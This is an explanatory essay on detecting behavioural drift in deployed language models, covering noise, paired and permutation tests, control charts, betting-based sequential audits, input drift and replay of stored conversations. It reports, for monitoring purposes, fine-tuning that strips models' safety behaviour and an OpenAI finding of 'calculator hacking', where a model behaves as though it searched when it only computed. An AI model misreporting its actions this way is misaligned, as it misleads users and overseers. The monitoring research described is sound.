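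Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured behaviour rather than ability. A model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Later, cheaper fine-tuning changes which abilities it displays in response to a given prompt, so its behaviour can shift a great deal while its abilities stay about the same.

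Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence came from testing the models on 500 composite numbers. The first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. On the composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". This suggests that neither version could test for primes and that the update had only changed the default guess.

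The revised study added 500 composite numbers, and its results support part of the objection. The June version called nearly every number composite, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test. But the March version classified about 70% of the composites correctly, which a model that always answers "prime" could not do. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the difference from Narayanan and Kapoor's results. They left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas the revised study drew composites at random, and more than half of the composites in its range are even. A model that can only identify even numbers would do well on the random set and badly on theirs. So the March version probably had some modest skill that the June version did not display with the same prompt, but the test cannot show whether the June version had lost it.

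The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put its programs between formatting marks, which made them fail when a testing site ran the replies unedited. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the first version of the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When the researchers removed the extra text for the revision, the share of programs that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. An operator whose software ran the June replies unedited would still have seen nine out of ten fail, even though the code had improved.

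## How can a real shift be told from ordinary variation?

In September 2026 the software company Verne tested the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 school mathematics problems, changing nothing between runs. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) reports that accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, a spread of 4.7 points, even though the prompts, provider and temperature (0.7) were the same. Scores differed by at least 3 points in 10 of the 45 pairs of runs, so an operator who treated every such gap as a real change would have raised a false alarm in 22% of comparisons.

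Some models are much noisier than others. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, ran every condition three times. The standard deviation between repeats ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 points for Kimi K3 in another. If a single run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, because both runs are noisy. If the model hasn't changed, that difference will fall within $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$ about 95% of the time. That threshold is about 0.5 points for the steadiest case and 6.8 points for the noisiest. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation, but the thresholds are far enough apart that a 3-point gap could be a real change in one model and ordinary noise in another.

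Judge models also add noise. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. Lowering the monitored model's temperature does reduce variation between runs. Verne's range shrank to 0.67 points over five runs at temperature zero, and the answer changed on only one problem. But if the product uses a higher temperature, the operator is monitoring a setting that its users never see.

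### Comparing answers to the same questions

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because one set of questions happens to be harder than another. If $A$ is the score on a question $x$, the total variance is the data noise plus the prediction noise:

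$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[A \mid x]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A \mid x]\big)$$

Verne used the same 150 problems in every run, so the spread of its ten scores comes only from prediction noise. The standard deviation of the scores is about 1.7 points. If each run had drawn 150 new problems of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been about 3.0 points, since $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16 / 150} \approx 0.030$. Reusing the problems therefore removed about 70% of the variance.

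The same thing happens when an operator compares an old version $A$ with a new version $B$. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

Questions that are hard for the old version are usually hard for the new one too, so the two versions' scores have positive covariance. The difference between their scores is therefore less noisy when both answer the same questions than when each answers a separate set. A paired test takes advantage of this by comparing their results on each question.

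Suppose two runs give different results on 17 of the 150 problems, and the second run loses 12 of these and gains 5, for a net loss of 7 problems, or 4.7 points. If nothing has changed, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven comes up about 14% of the time. If the runs instead disagree on only 7 problems and the second run loses all of them, the score falls by the same 4.7 points, but such a one-sided result would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time. Comparing only the average scores would not distinguish these cases. When Arnob applied a paired test to Verne's 45 pairs of runs, it flagged none of them.

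Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, which pairing can't remove. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, two models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to 2 to 4 points. For Verne's test, Arnob estimates that a single run of 150 problems can reliably detect a change of 8.15 points. Five repeats lower this to 3.6 points, and ten repeats of 500 problems lower it to 1.4. Repeats don't reduce data noise, though, so beyond a certain number only more questions help.

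### How many answers a comparison needs

Production traffic offers few pairs of identical requests, so the operator needs more data instead. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar{p}$, *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size and power, gives the number of observations needed in each group as

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

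Here $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate and $1-\beta$ is the power, the probability of detecting the change if it is real. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.960 and 0.842. For a refusal rate that rises from 2% to 3%, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.960 \times 0.2208 + 0.842 \times 0.2207)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

To detect a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3%, the operator needs about 3,800 answers from before the change and another 3,800 from after it. A rise from 2% to 4% takes only about 1,100 per period, while a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 13,800. A customer group that sends 100 requests a week would need 38 weeks on each side to show the rise to 3%, which is one reason to pool small groups. These figures also assume that the answers are independent. If one frustrated user repeats a request ten times and gets ten refusals, those refusals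 provide much less information than refusals to ten different people, so counting conversations may be safer than counting answers.

Monitoring many measures at once increases the number of false alarms. Forty measures, each tested daily with a false alarm rate of 1%, produce on average $40 \times 0.01 \times 30 = 12$ false alarms in a 30-day month. If the measures are independent, at least one false alarm occurs on about a third of all days. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will probably start to ignore alarms altogether.

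The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the forty measures then gets a rate of 0.025%, and the expected number of false alarms falls from 12 a month to 0.3. The correction also lowers sensitivity. To detect the rise from 2% to 3% with the same power, the operator needs about 9,900 answers per period, compared with 5,700 at the uncorrected 1% level. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), for example, applied the somewhat less strict Holm correction to 78 pairwise comparisons and detected no differences among its closely matched configurations, because the gaps were smaller than a single run could reveal. An operator can limit the loss of sensitivity by letting only a few important measures raise alarms and using the rest to diagnose those alarms.

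### The permutation test

The sample-size formula applies to rates. Answer lengths, tone scores and embedding distances often have irregular distributions that no simple formula fits. For these measures, a permutation test uses the data to estimate how large a difference chance can produce.

To illustrate the test, suppose a model answered the same prompt four times in the baseline period and four times this week. The baseline answers were 200, 215, 225 and 240 tokens long, and this week's were 150, 170, 190 and 210.

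1. Calculate the observed difference. The averages are 220 and 180, so the difference is 40 tokens.
2. Put all eight lengths in one pool and remove the labels "baseline" and "this week". If nothing has changed, any four of the eight could just as well have come from the baseline period.
3. Divide the pool into two new groups of four and calculate the difference between their averages.
4. Do this for every possible division. There are 70 here. With larger samples the number is too great, so software draws several thousand divisions at random.
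5. Count the divisions with a difference of at least 40 tokens in either direction. There are four, so the p-value, the share of divisions that match or exceed the observed difference, is 4/70, or 5.7%.

This result misses the 5% level, even though the new answers look clearly shorter. No result could reach that level with three answers on each side, because there are only 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three, and the observed one and its swapped version make up 10% of them.

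The operator can replace the average with any other measure, such as the 95th percentile. The population stability index, which the previous section used to compare tool shares, has fixed thresholds that ignore sample size. The operator can repeatedly shuffle whole tasks between the two periods and recalculate the index each time to see how large it gets by chance with that amount of traffic.

The shuffling has to match the structure of the data. With a probe set, the operator should swap old and new answers only within the same prompt, since otherwise the differences between prompts add noise. With production traffic, the operator should keep all answers from one conversation together when shuffling.

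A small p-value doesn't show that a change matters. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens and each period has 100,000 answers, a difference of two tokens is significant at the 5% level. The operator therefore has to decide separately how large a change is worth acting on.

### Control charts and the cumulative sum

A monitor gets new figures every day, so a single comparison of two samples isn't enough. Factories have long handled this with control charts, which AWS also recommends for detecting drift in AI systems. The standard version, the Shewhart chart, plots each new value and raises an alarm if a value lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean.

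Suppose a refusal rate averages 4% and its daily values have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The three-standard-deviation limits are 2.8% and 5.2%. If the values follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, so a false alarm occurs every 370 days on average. This figure is called the average run length. If the true rate rises permanently to 4.2%, most daily values still fall well inside the limits, and the first alarm takes 155 days on average.

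The Shewhart chart is slow here because it judges each day separately and ignores a long series of slightly high values. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces to work by Page in 1954, adds those small deviations together. As *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains, the first step is to express each value $x_i$ as a number of standard deviations from the baseline mean, $y_i = (x_i - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$. The chart then keeps one running total for increases and another for decreases:

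$$C_i^+ = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + y_i - k) \qquad C_i^- = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^- - y_i - k)$$

Both totals start at zero, and an alarm goes off when either exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ from each day's deviation keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. A total can't fall below zero, so a long run of low values can't offset a later rise. If every day's value is 1.5 standard deviations too high and $k$ is 0.5, the upper total grows by 1 a day and passes a limit of 5 on the sixth day.

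The best $k$ is half the shift the operator wants to find. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, this gives the shortest detection time for that shift among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. The table gives average run lengths for a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. Most of the figures come from the textbook chapter. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from a statistics software company, gives matching values and is the source of the row for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

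| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | – |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

In the refusal example, the CUSUM would detect the rise to 4.2% after 38 days on average, compared with 155 for the Shewhart chart, and would give slightly fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster for shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, so it makes sense to run both. The head start in the last column sets both totals to half the limit instead of zero, so the operator finds out sooner if a fault remains after a repair. An exponentially weighted moving average chart gives recent values more weight than old ones. With common settings, it takes 40 days on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and 2.4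 days to detect a shift of three standard deviations.

These run lengths assume independent, normally distributed values and a known baseline, and daily refusal rates meet none of these conditions exactly. A weekly cycle produces several high values in a row even when nothing has changed, but the operator can remove this effect by comparing Mondays with Mondays. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that, even without independence, a chart that raises an alarm whenever a valid p-value is at or below $\alpha$ has an average time to a false alarm of at least $1/(2\alpha) + 1/2$. With $\alpha = 0.0027$, the guaranteed average is about 186 days rather than 370.

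### Fixed and rolling baselines

Every chart also depends on where the mean $\mu_0$ comes from. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, quality control usually takes the mean from a target or a preliminary period and keeps it fixed, while methods for detecting drift in machine learning mostly use the average of all values so far. Monitoring dashboards often have a third option, a rolling average of recent weeks.

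A rolling baseline adjusts automatically to seasons and planned changes, but it hides slow drift, much as a comparison with the previous week does. Suppose the refusal rate starts at 4% and rises by 0.02 points a day. The average of the previous 28 days is centred 14.5 days in the past, so today's underlying rate is never more than 0.29 points above it. A Shewhart chart with limits 1.2 points on either side of that average would seldom signal, even though the refusal rate reaches 11.3% after a year. With a fixed baseline of 4%, the underlying rate reaches the upper limit after 60 days. If the baseline is the average of all past values, it rises half as fast as the refusal rate, so after a year the rate is only about 3.7 points above the baseline despite having risen 7.3 points.

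Rolling baselines also absorb sudden changes over time. If the rate jumps from 4% to 5% and nobody reacts, the baseline will be 5% four weeks later and the chart will look normal again.

An outdated fixed baseline can keep the chart in constant alarm, which hides recent problems. An operator who also keeps a rolling baseline can use it to detect sudden changes, and use the fixed one to measure the total change since the last system review.

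### Testing by betting

An operator who compares a new model version with the old one usually wants to stop testing as soon as the evidence is clear. Ordinary significance tests aren't reliable when used this way, because they assume a sample size chosen in advance. If the operator tests at the 5% level after every batch of answers and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the overall false alarm rate rises above 5%.

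Testing by betting solves the problem by measuring evidence by the wealth of an imaginary gambler. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) gives a simple version for pairs of answers. The gambler starts with one unit of wealth and, before each pair, bets a fixed fraction $f$ of their current wealth that a chosen side will be better. A win multiplies the wealth by $1+f$, a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the two sides are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1 for any $f$.

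To monitor length, the gambler could bet that the new version's answer is the longer one. If $f = 0.2$ and nothing has changed, the average multiplier is $0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1$. If the new answer is longer 70% of the time, the gambler's wealth typically grows by about 6% per pair and reaches 20 after roughly 50 pairs.

The alarm rule comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 theorem. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 20. If many gamblers each stopped on reaching 20, and more than 5% of them got there, their winnings alone would lift the average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Because the bound covers the whole monitoring period, the operator can check the wealth after every answer and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate. Statisticians call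 such a measure of evidence an e-value.

### The behavioural shift auditing test

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) applies this idea to changes in a model's behaviour. The test sends each prompt $x_i$ to a baseline model and to the current model. A behaviour function, such as a toxicity classifier, scores each answer from 0 to 1, giving $s_i$ for the baseline model and $s'_i$ for the current model.

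In the simple game the gambler has to know in advance which way the behaviour will change. Here a small neural network $\phi$ learns what to bet on. It takes a behaviour score and returns a number between $-q$ and $q$, where $q$ is below one half, and it trains to give high numbers to scores typical of the baseline model and low numbers to scores typical of the current one. For a batch $t$ of $b$ prompts, the betting score is

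$$S_t = \prod_{i=1}^{b} \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(s_i) - \phi_{t-1}(s'_i)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

The subscript $t-1$ means that the network has trained only on earlier batches. It has to place its bet before it sees the new scores, or the game would not be fair. The limit on $q$ keeps every factor positive, so one bad bet can't wipe out the wealth. The wealth starts at $W_0 = 1$ and changes with each batch:

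$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times S_t$$

The test reports a change as soon as $W_t \geq 1/\alpha$, which is 20 when $\alpha = 0.05$. With a betting score of 1.1 in every batch, the wealth is 19.2 after 31 batches and 21.1 after 32, so the alarm comes at the 32nd batch, or after 3,200 prompts at 100 per batch. A larger change gives higher betting scores and an earlier alarm. With a steady score of 1.35, the alarm comes after 10 batches.

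The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest change that the operator is willing to accept. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between the two distributions of scores as the largest average gap that any allowed network could find between them:

$$D = \sup_{\phi}\; \mathrm{E}\big[\phi(s) - \phi(s')\big]$$

If the change $D$ is within the tolerance $\epsilon$, the average numerator in the betting score is at most $1 + \epsilon$, which never exceeds $e^{\epsilon}$. Dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ therefore stops the wealth from growing on average. The division applies to every prompt, so the effect of even a small tolerance compounds. Over a batch of 100 prompts, $\epsilon = 0.0038$ divides the wealth by about 1.5, while $\epsilon = 0.076$ divides it by about 2,000.

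#### Toxicity and translation

In the toxicity experiments, the researchers trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers to remove their safety behaviour, and saved ten versions of each during training. They compared each version with its original at $\epsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, using batches of 100 prompts and up to 2,000 prompts per run, with 48 runs for each version. The test detected a difference in almost 80% of runs even for the versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further away.

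To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. The betting test's false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. For comparison, they ran an ordinary test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They repeated it on all the data so far after each batch of 25 prompts. Its false alarm rates were 8.3%, 0% and 8.3%, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the betting test. Each model had only 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms and 4.2% is one. The results agree with the theory, but the experiment is too small to confirm it, so the mathematical proof is a better reason to trust the betting test.

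The researchers chose the tolerance, $\epsilon$, by measuring changes whose importance they could already judge. For a strict tolerance, they compared Llama 3 with itself at different settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7, and got a distance of 0.0038. For a lenient one, they used the distance of 0.076 between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less. They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five versions became more toxic, and at low tolerances the test detected each of them in every run. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached the actual distance. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, exceeding even the one tuned to refuse less.

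For translation, the tolerance $\epsilon$ was based on the difference that better prompting makes. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177, and gave $\epsilon = 0.0072$. The multilingual model Aya-23-8B scored 0.297, and the test distinguished it from Llama 3 8B in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. Worked examples raised the larger Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was much wider, at 0.0604. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, about the same as Llama 3 70B with worked examples, and the test detected no change in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

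A tolerance estimated in one set-up can't be reused in another. When the researchers gave the network more training data, their estimates of the distance for the more heavily altered models kept rising until the data ran out. An operator therefore has to estimate the tolerance $\epsilon$ with the same network, batch size and number of prompts as the test will use. They also need continued access to the old model or a large stock of its answers.

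### Extensions since 2024

The models in these experiments were current around 2024. The proof of the false alarm rate doesn't depend on the model, but the number of prompts needed to find a change does. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a betting test on the newer Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 simulated streams of answers in which another model answered 30% of the requests. The test detected the substitution in more than 99% of streams, after an average of about 28 answers when the substitute was a Qwen3 model of a different size and about 68 when it was an unrelated model. With no substitution, it raised a false alarm in 0.45% of streams, compared with 2.35% for an older sequential test. It was much less sensitive when the substitute was the same model at a different temperature, detecting this subtler change within 200 answers in only 0.95% of streams.

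*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine evidence from many measures. A Bonferroni correction for 40 measures raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 800. A measure whose wealth grows by a factor of 1.1 per batch then triggers the alarm after 71 batches instead of 32. Averaging the 40 wealths and keeping the threshold at 20 is never slower than the Bonferroni correction, and it is faster when many measures change together. Multiplying the wealths is even faster when many measures change together, but losses on unchanged measures can cancel a gain on one that has changed. Multiplication also requires the measures to be independent, and the length and tone of the same answers are not independent.

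Human labels are often the scarcest resource. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) combines automatic predictions for all prompts with human labels for a few, and uses each label to correct the error in the predictions. The test updates its wealth, a running measure of the evidence, after every label, so people can stop labelling as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

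In a betting test that runs for months, the gambler may also lose most of the wealth before anything changes. In the simple game with $f = 0.2$, the typical wealth after 365 uneventful pairs is about 0.0006. If the new answers then become longer 70% of the time, the alarm takes about 170 pairs instead of 50. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) avoids this by spreading the bets over all possible starting dates of the change, so that some of the money has not yet been bet when the change comes.

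Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use the same idea to monitor one stream of texts without running the old model alongside it. A calibration set of earlier texts $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ takes the old model's place. At each step the gambler chooses a function $f_t$ that should be higher after the change, and the return is the difference between its value for the new text and its average over the calibration set:

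$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i) \qquad M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t)$$

The 1 added to $M_{t-1}$ is the new money for a bet that starts at that step, and $\lambda_t$ sets the stake. An alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. Unlike the guarantee of Richter and colleagues, this one makes $1/\alpha$ the minimum average time to a false alarm. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ would therefore allow one every 20 texts on average, and an operator who wants at most one per 10,000 texts needs a threshold of 10,000. The proof holds only as the calibration set becomes large, but 30 texts were enough in the experiments.

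Zhou and colleagues tested the method on draft medical notes from an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, and on doctors' edits to those drafts. The notes came from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. All the monitors that learned what to look for detected the update much faster than those that used a fixed measure. One monitor had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the texts, and these questions showed that the drafts had become shorter and better organised, and that doctors less often had to restructure them or remove unnecessary content.

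## Has the model changed, or only what people ask it?

A permutation test or a control chart can show that a measure has changed by more than chance would explain, but not whether the model or its users caused the change. Take an assistant that refuses 1% of general questions and 11% of medical ones. While medical questions make up 10% of traffic, the overall refusal rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 11\% = 2.0\%$$

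If medical questions grow to 20% of traffic, perhaps because a clinic starts recommending the product, the rate becomes

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 11\% = 3.0\%$$

Suppose a model refuses 11% of medical questions and 1% of all others. If medical questions grow from 10% to 20% of traffic, the overall refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%, even though the model treats each kind of question exactly as before. With enough traffic, a significance test will confirm the rise, but this doesn't show that the model has changed. Input drift can also hide a change in the model. If refusals of medical questions instead fall from 11% to 6% while their share of traffic doubles, the overall rate is $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 6\% = 2.0\%$, the same as at the start.

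Bajaj puts silent provider updates and input drift in one class of failure and lists the same warning signs for both, including answer length and user satisfaction. To tell an update from input drift, the operator has to either record what people ask or hold it constant.

### Reporting by group and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to report each group separately. In the first example the two refusal rates stay flat at 1% and 11%, which points to the mix of questions. An operator who wants a single figure can reweight the new period, which means applying the old shares to the new rates. If $w_g^{\text{old}}$ is the old share of group $g$ and $r_g^{\text{new}}$ its new refusal rate, the reweighted rate is

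$$R = \sum_g w_g^{\text{old}} \, r_g^{\text{new}}$$

The first example gives $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 11\% = 2.0\%$, so the whole rise came from the change in mix. The second gives $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 6\% = 1.5\%$, a fall that did not show in the overall rate.

Both remedies assume that the mix of questions within each group stays the same. Suppose half of the medical questions ask for general information, which the model refuses 2% of the time, and half ask about doses, which it refuses 20% of the time, so the overall medical refusal rate is 11%. If dose questions grow to three quarters of the group, that rate rises to 15.5% even though the model hasn't changed. Finer groups would reveal this shift, but each would contain fewer answers.

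Reweighting also gives zero weight to any topic that was absent from the old period, so new topics need their own line in the report. And it magnifies noise in topics that have become rare. If a topic falls from 30% of traffic to 1%, that 1% of answers gets 30% of the weight.

A labelling model also classifies questions as medical or non-medical. If it starts to count borderline wellness questions as medical, and the deployed model rarely refuses these, the medical refusal rate falls even though the deployed model's behaviour hasn't changed. The operator should therefore freeze the labelling model, as it does the judge.

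### How much the questions change

The mix of requests to Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed a great deal within six months. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from April to September 2024, from people who had not used the product in the previous three months. Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The shift came mostly from new users who wanted different things, while people who kept using the product barely changed their habits.

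That suggests an easy check, following only the people present in both periods. If their refusal rate is steady while the overall rate climbs, newcomers are the more likely cause. But a language model produced the labels behind these figures. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted their prompts from earlier work in which a model's labels of a conversation's purpose agreed only moderately with people's labels, with a kappa of 0.57.

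*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures change in prompts without predefined groups. It uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and MAUVE, a similarity score that approaches 1 when two collections of text look alike. Random samples of the English prompts scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from earlier and later periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different regions averaged 0.05. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat contains an unusual number of heavy users, so these scores may not apply to an ordinary product.

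*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that an operator can use to track input drift in its own traffic. The operator converts the baseline prompts to embeddings, groups them into clusters and fixes the cluster centres. It then assigns each new prompt to the nearest centre and compares each cluster's share of the new prompts with its share of the baseline. In the paper's tests, sensitivity improved little beyond six to ten clusters.

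Privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading the prompts at all. ProxyDrift, a Microsoft system that Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, gives each request 21 labels, such as purpose, formality and language, and lets only the labels leave the protected environment. For each label it compares the two sets of shares, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

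$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_j \left(p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}\right)} \qquad m_j = \frac{p_j + q_j}{2}$$

For the assistant above, $P$ is 90% and 10% and $Q$ is 80% and 20%, which gives a distance of 0.12. This drift raised the refusal rate by half, even though the distance looks small. The distance measures only how far the mix has moved, not how differently the model treats the groups, so it cannot replace reweighting.

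Input and output alarms are more useful together. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for models that choose among listed options, computes input drift using only the text describing the situation, and tracks the model's confidence and choices separately. It sets each alarm so that at most 5% of unchanged streams trigger it. If only the output alarm goes off, the model is the more likely cause. If both go off, the operator still has to find out whether the change in questions explains the change in answers.

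### Asking the same questions again

A fixed probe set removes input drift, but its results apply to production only if the probes resemble real requests. Levit and colleagues tested this for requests to create Excel files. They divided the distance between test set and traffic by the average distance after random shuffling of the test set's shares, $\bar{d}_{\text{shuffled}}$:

$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{\bar{d}_{\text{shuffled}}}\right)$$

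Microsoft's older hand-made test set scored 0.284 for how closely it matched a week of traffic from April 2026, combined over all the labels. A perfect match scores 1, and a match no better than chance scores 0. Synthetic requests built to match the traffic scored 0.917. The product's accuracy grade was 3.71 out of 5 on the synthetic requests, compared with 4.29 on the old set. The old set could still have revealed a change in the model, but it gave too favourable a picture of what users got.

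Updating the probe set reintroduces input drift, because a change in score can then come from the new questions as well as from the model. An operator can run both the old and new sets on the day of the switch and start a separate baseline for the new set.

Replaying stored requests gives a more realistic test. The operator takes real conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has another version of the model write the next answer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers used this method to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

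The researchers' forecast for GPT-5.4 could be wrong because people asked it different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the replay set-up differed from the live product. They separated the two errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on users' conversations with each model.

| First rate | Second rate | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations | Change in the conversations |
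| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations | GPT-5.4 in live use | Difference between replay and live product |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 in live use | Total forecast error |

The replay set-up caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. It therefore makes sense to replay the current model before blaming the questions or the new version for a gap between replay and production.

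OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that typical errors were much smaller, with a median factor of 1.5. On average, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, though it did better in 11 of 20 categories. It was more useful where behaviour changed substantially. Across three releases, it predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

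Williams and colleagues also measured how much the rates varied while the model name stayed the same. For the median category, the variation within one model's period of use was larger than the change from that model to the next. OpenAI updated system prompts during those periods, so input drift does not explain all of this variation. Even so, someone comparing rates before and after a release date could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

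Replay has a further problem with long conversations, because later user messages respond to the old model's answers. tianpan.co's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a new model that won only 47% of comparisons for this reason. Williams and colleagues avoid the mismatch by regenerating one answer per conversation, but this doesn't show how the conversation would have continued with the new model.

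### A frozen reference model as a control

An operator can run a comparison on current traffic instead of stored requests, which become outdated. Pan (2026) describes "shadow traffic", in which a candidate model receives a copy of every real request while users see only the current system's answers. For monitoring, the operator can send the copies to a frozen reference model, ideally the product's original version. Copying only a random sample of requests reduces the cost.

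The frozen reference works like a control group. If the product's refusal rate rises from 2.0% to 3.0% and the reference's does the same on the same requests, the product has not changed relative to the reference. If the product reaches 3.6% while the reference reaches 3.0%, the remaining 0.6 points belong to the product:

$$(3.6 - 2.0) - (3.0 - 2.0) = 0.6$$

The subtraction works only if the new mix changes both systems' refusal rates by the same amount. Suppose a different model refuses 1% of general questions and only 6% of medical ones. Its overall refusal rate would rise from 1.5% to 2.0% as the medical share doubled. Subtracting that 0.5-point rise from the product's 1.0-point rise would leave half a point that looks like behavioural drift, although neither model had changed. An old version of the same product is therefore a better control than another company's model.

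A shift in both systems' scores can also come from a change in the judge model, since the same judge usually scores both. The operator can check for this by rerunning the judge on the fixed set of labelled answers kept for that purpose.

Many models can also serve as controls for one another. Fronset, which runs a benchmark of hosted models and sells a service that routes requests among them, gives an example in *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved*. From 16 October 2026, the benchmark's scores drifted by fractions of a point, and on five tasks many models' scores moved together. Every model measured scored lower at extracting structure from documents, while most scored higher at writing public responses. On a financial scenario analysis task, several models' scores fell by the same amount, 0.07.

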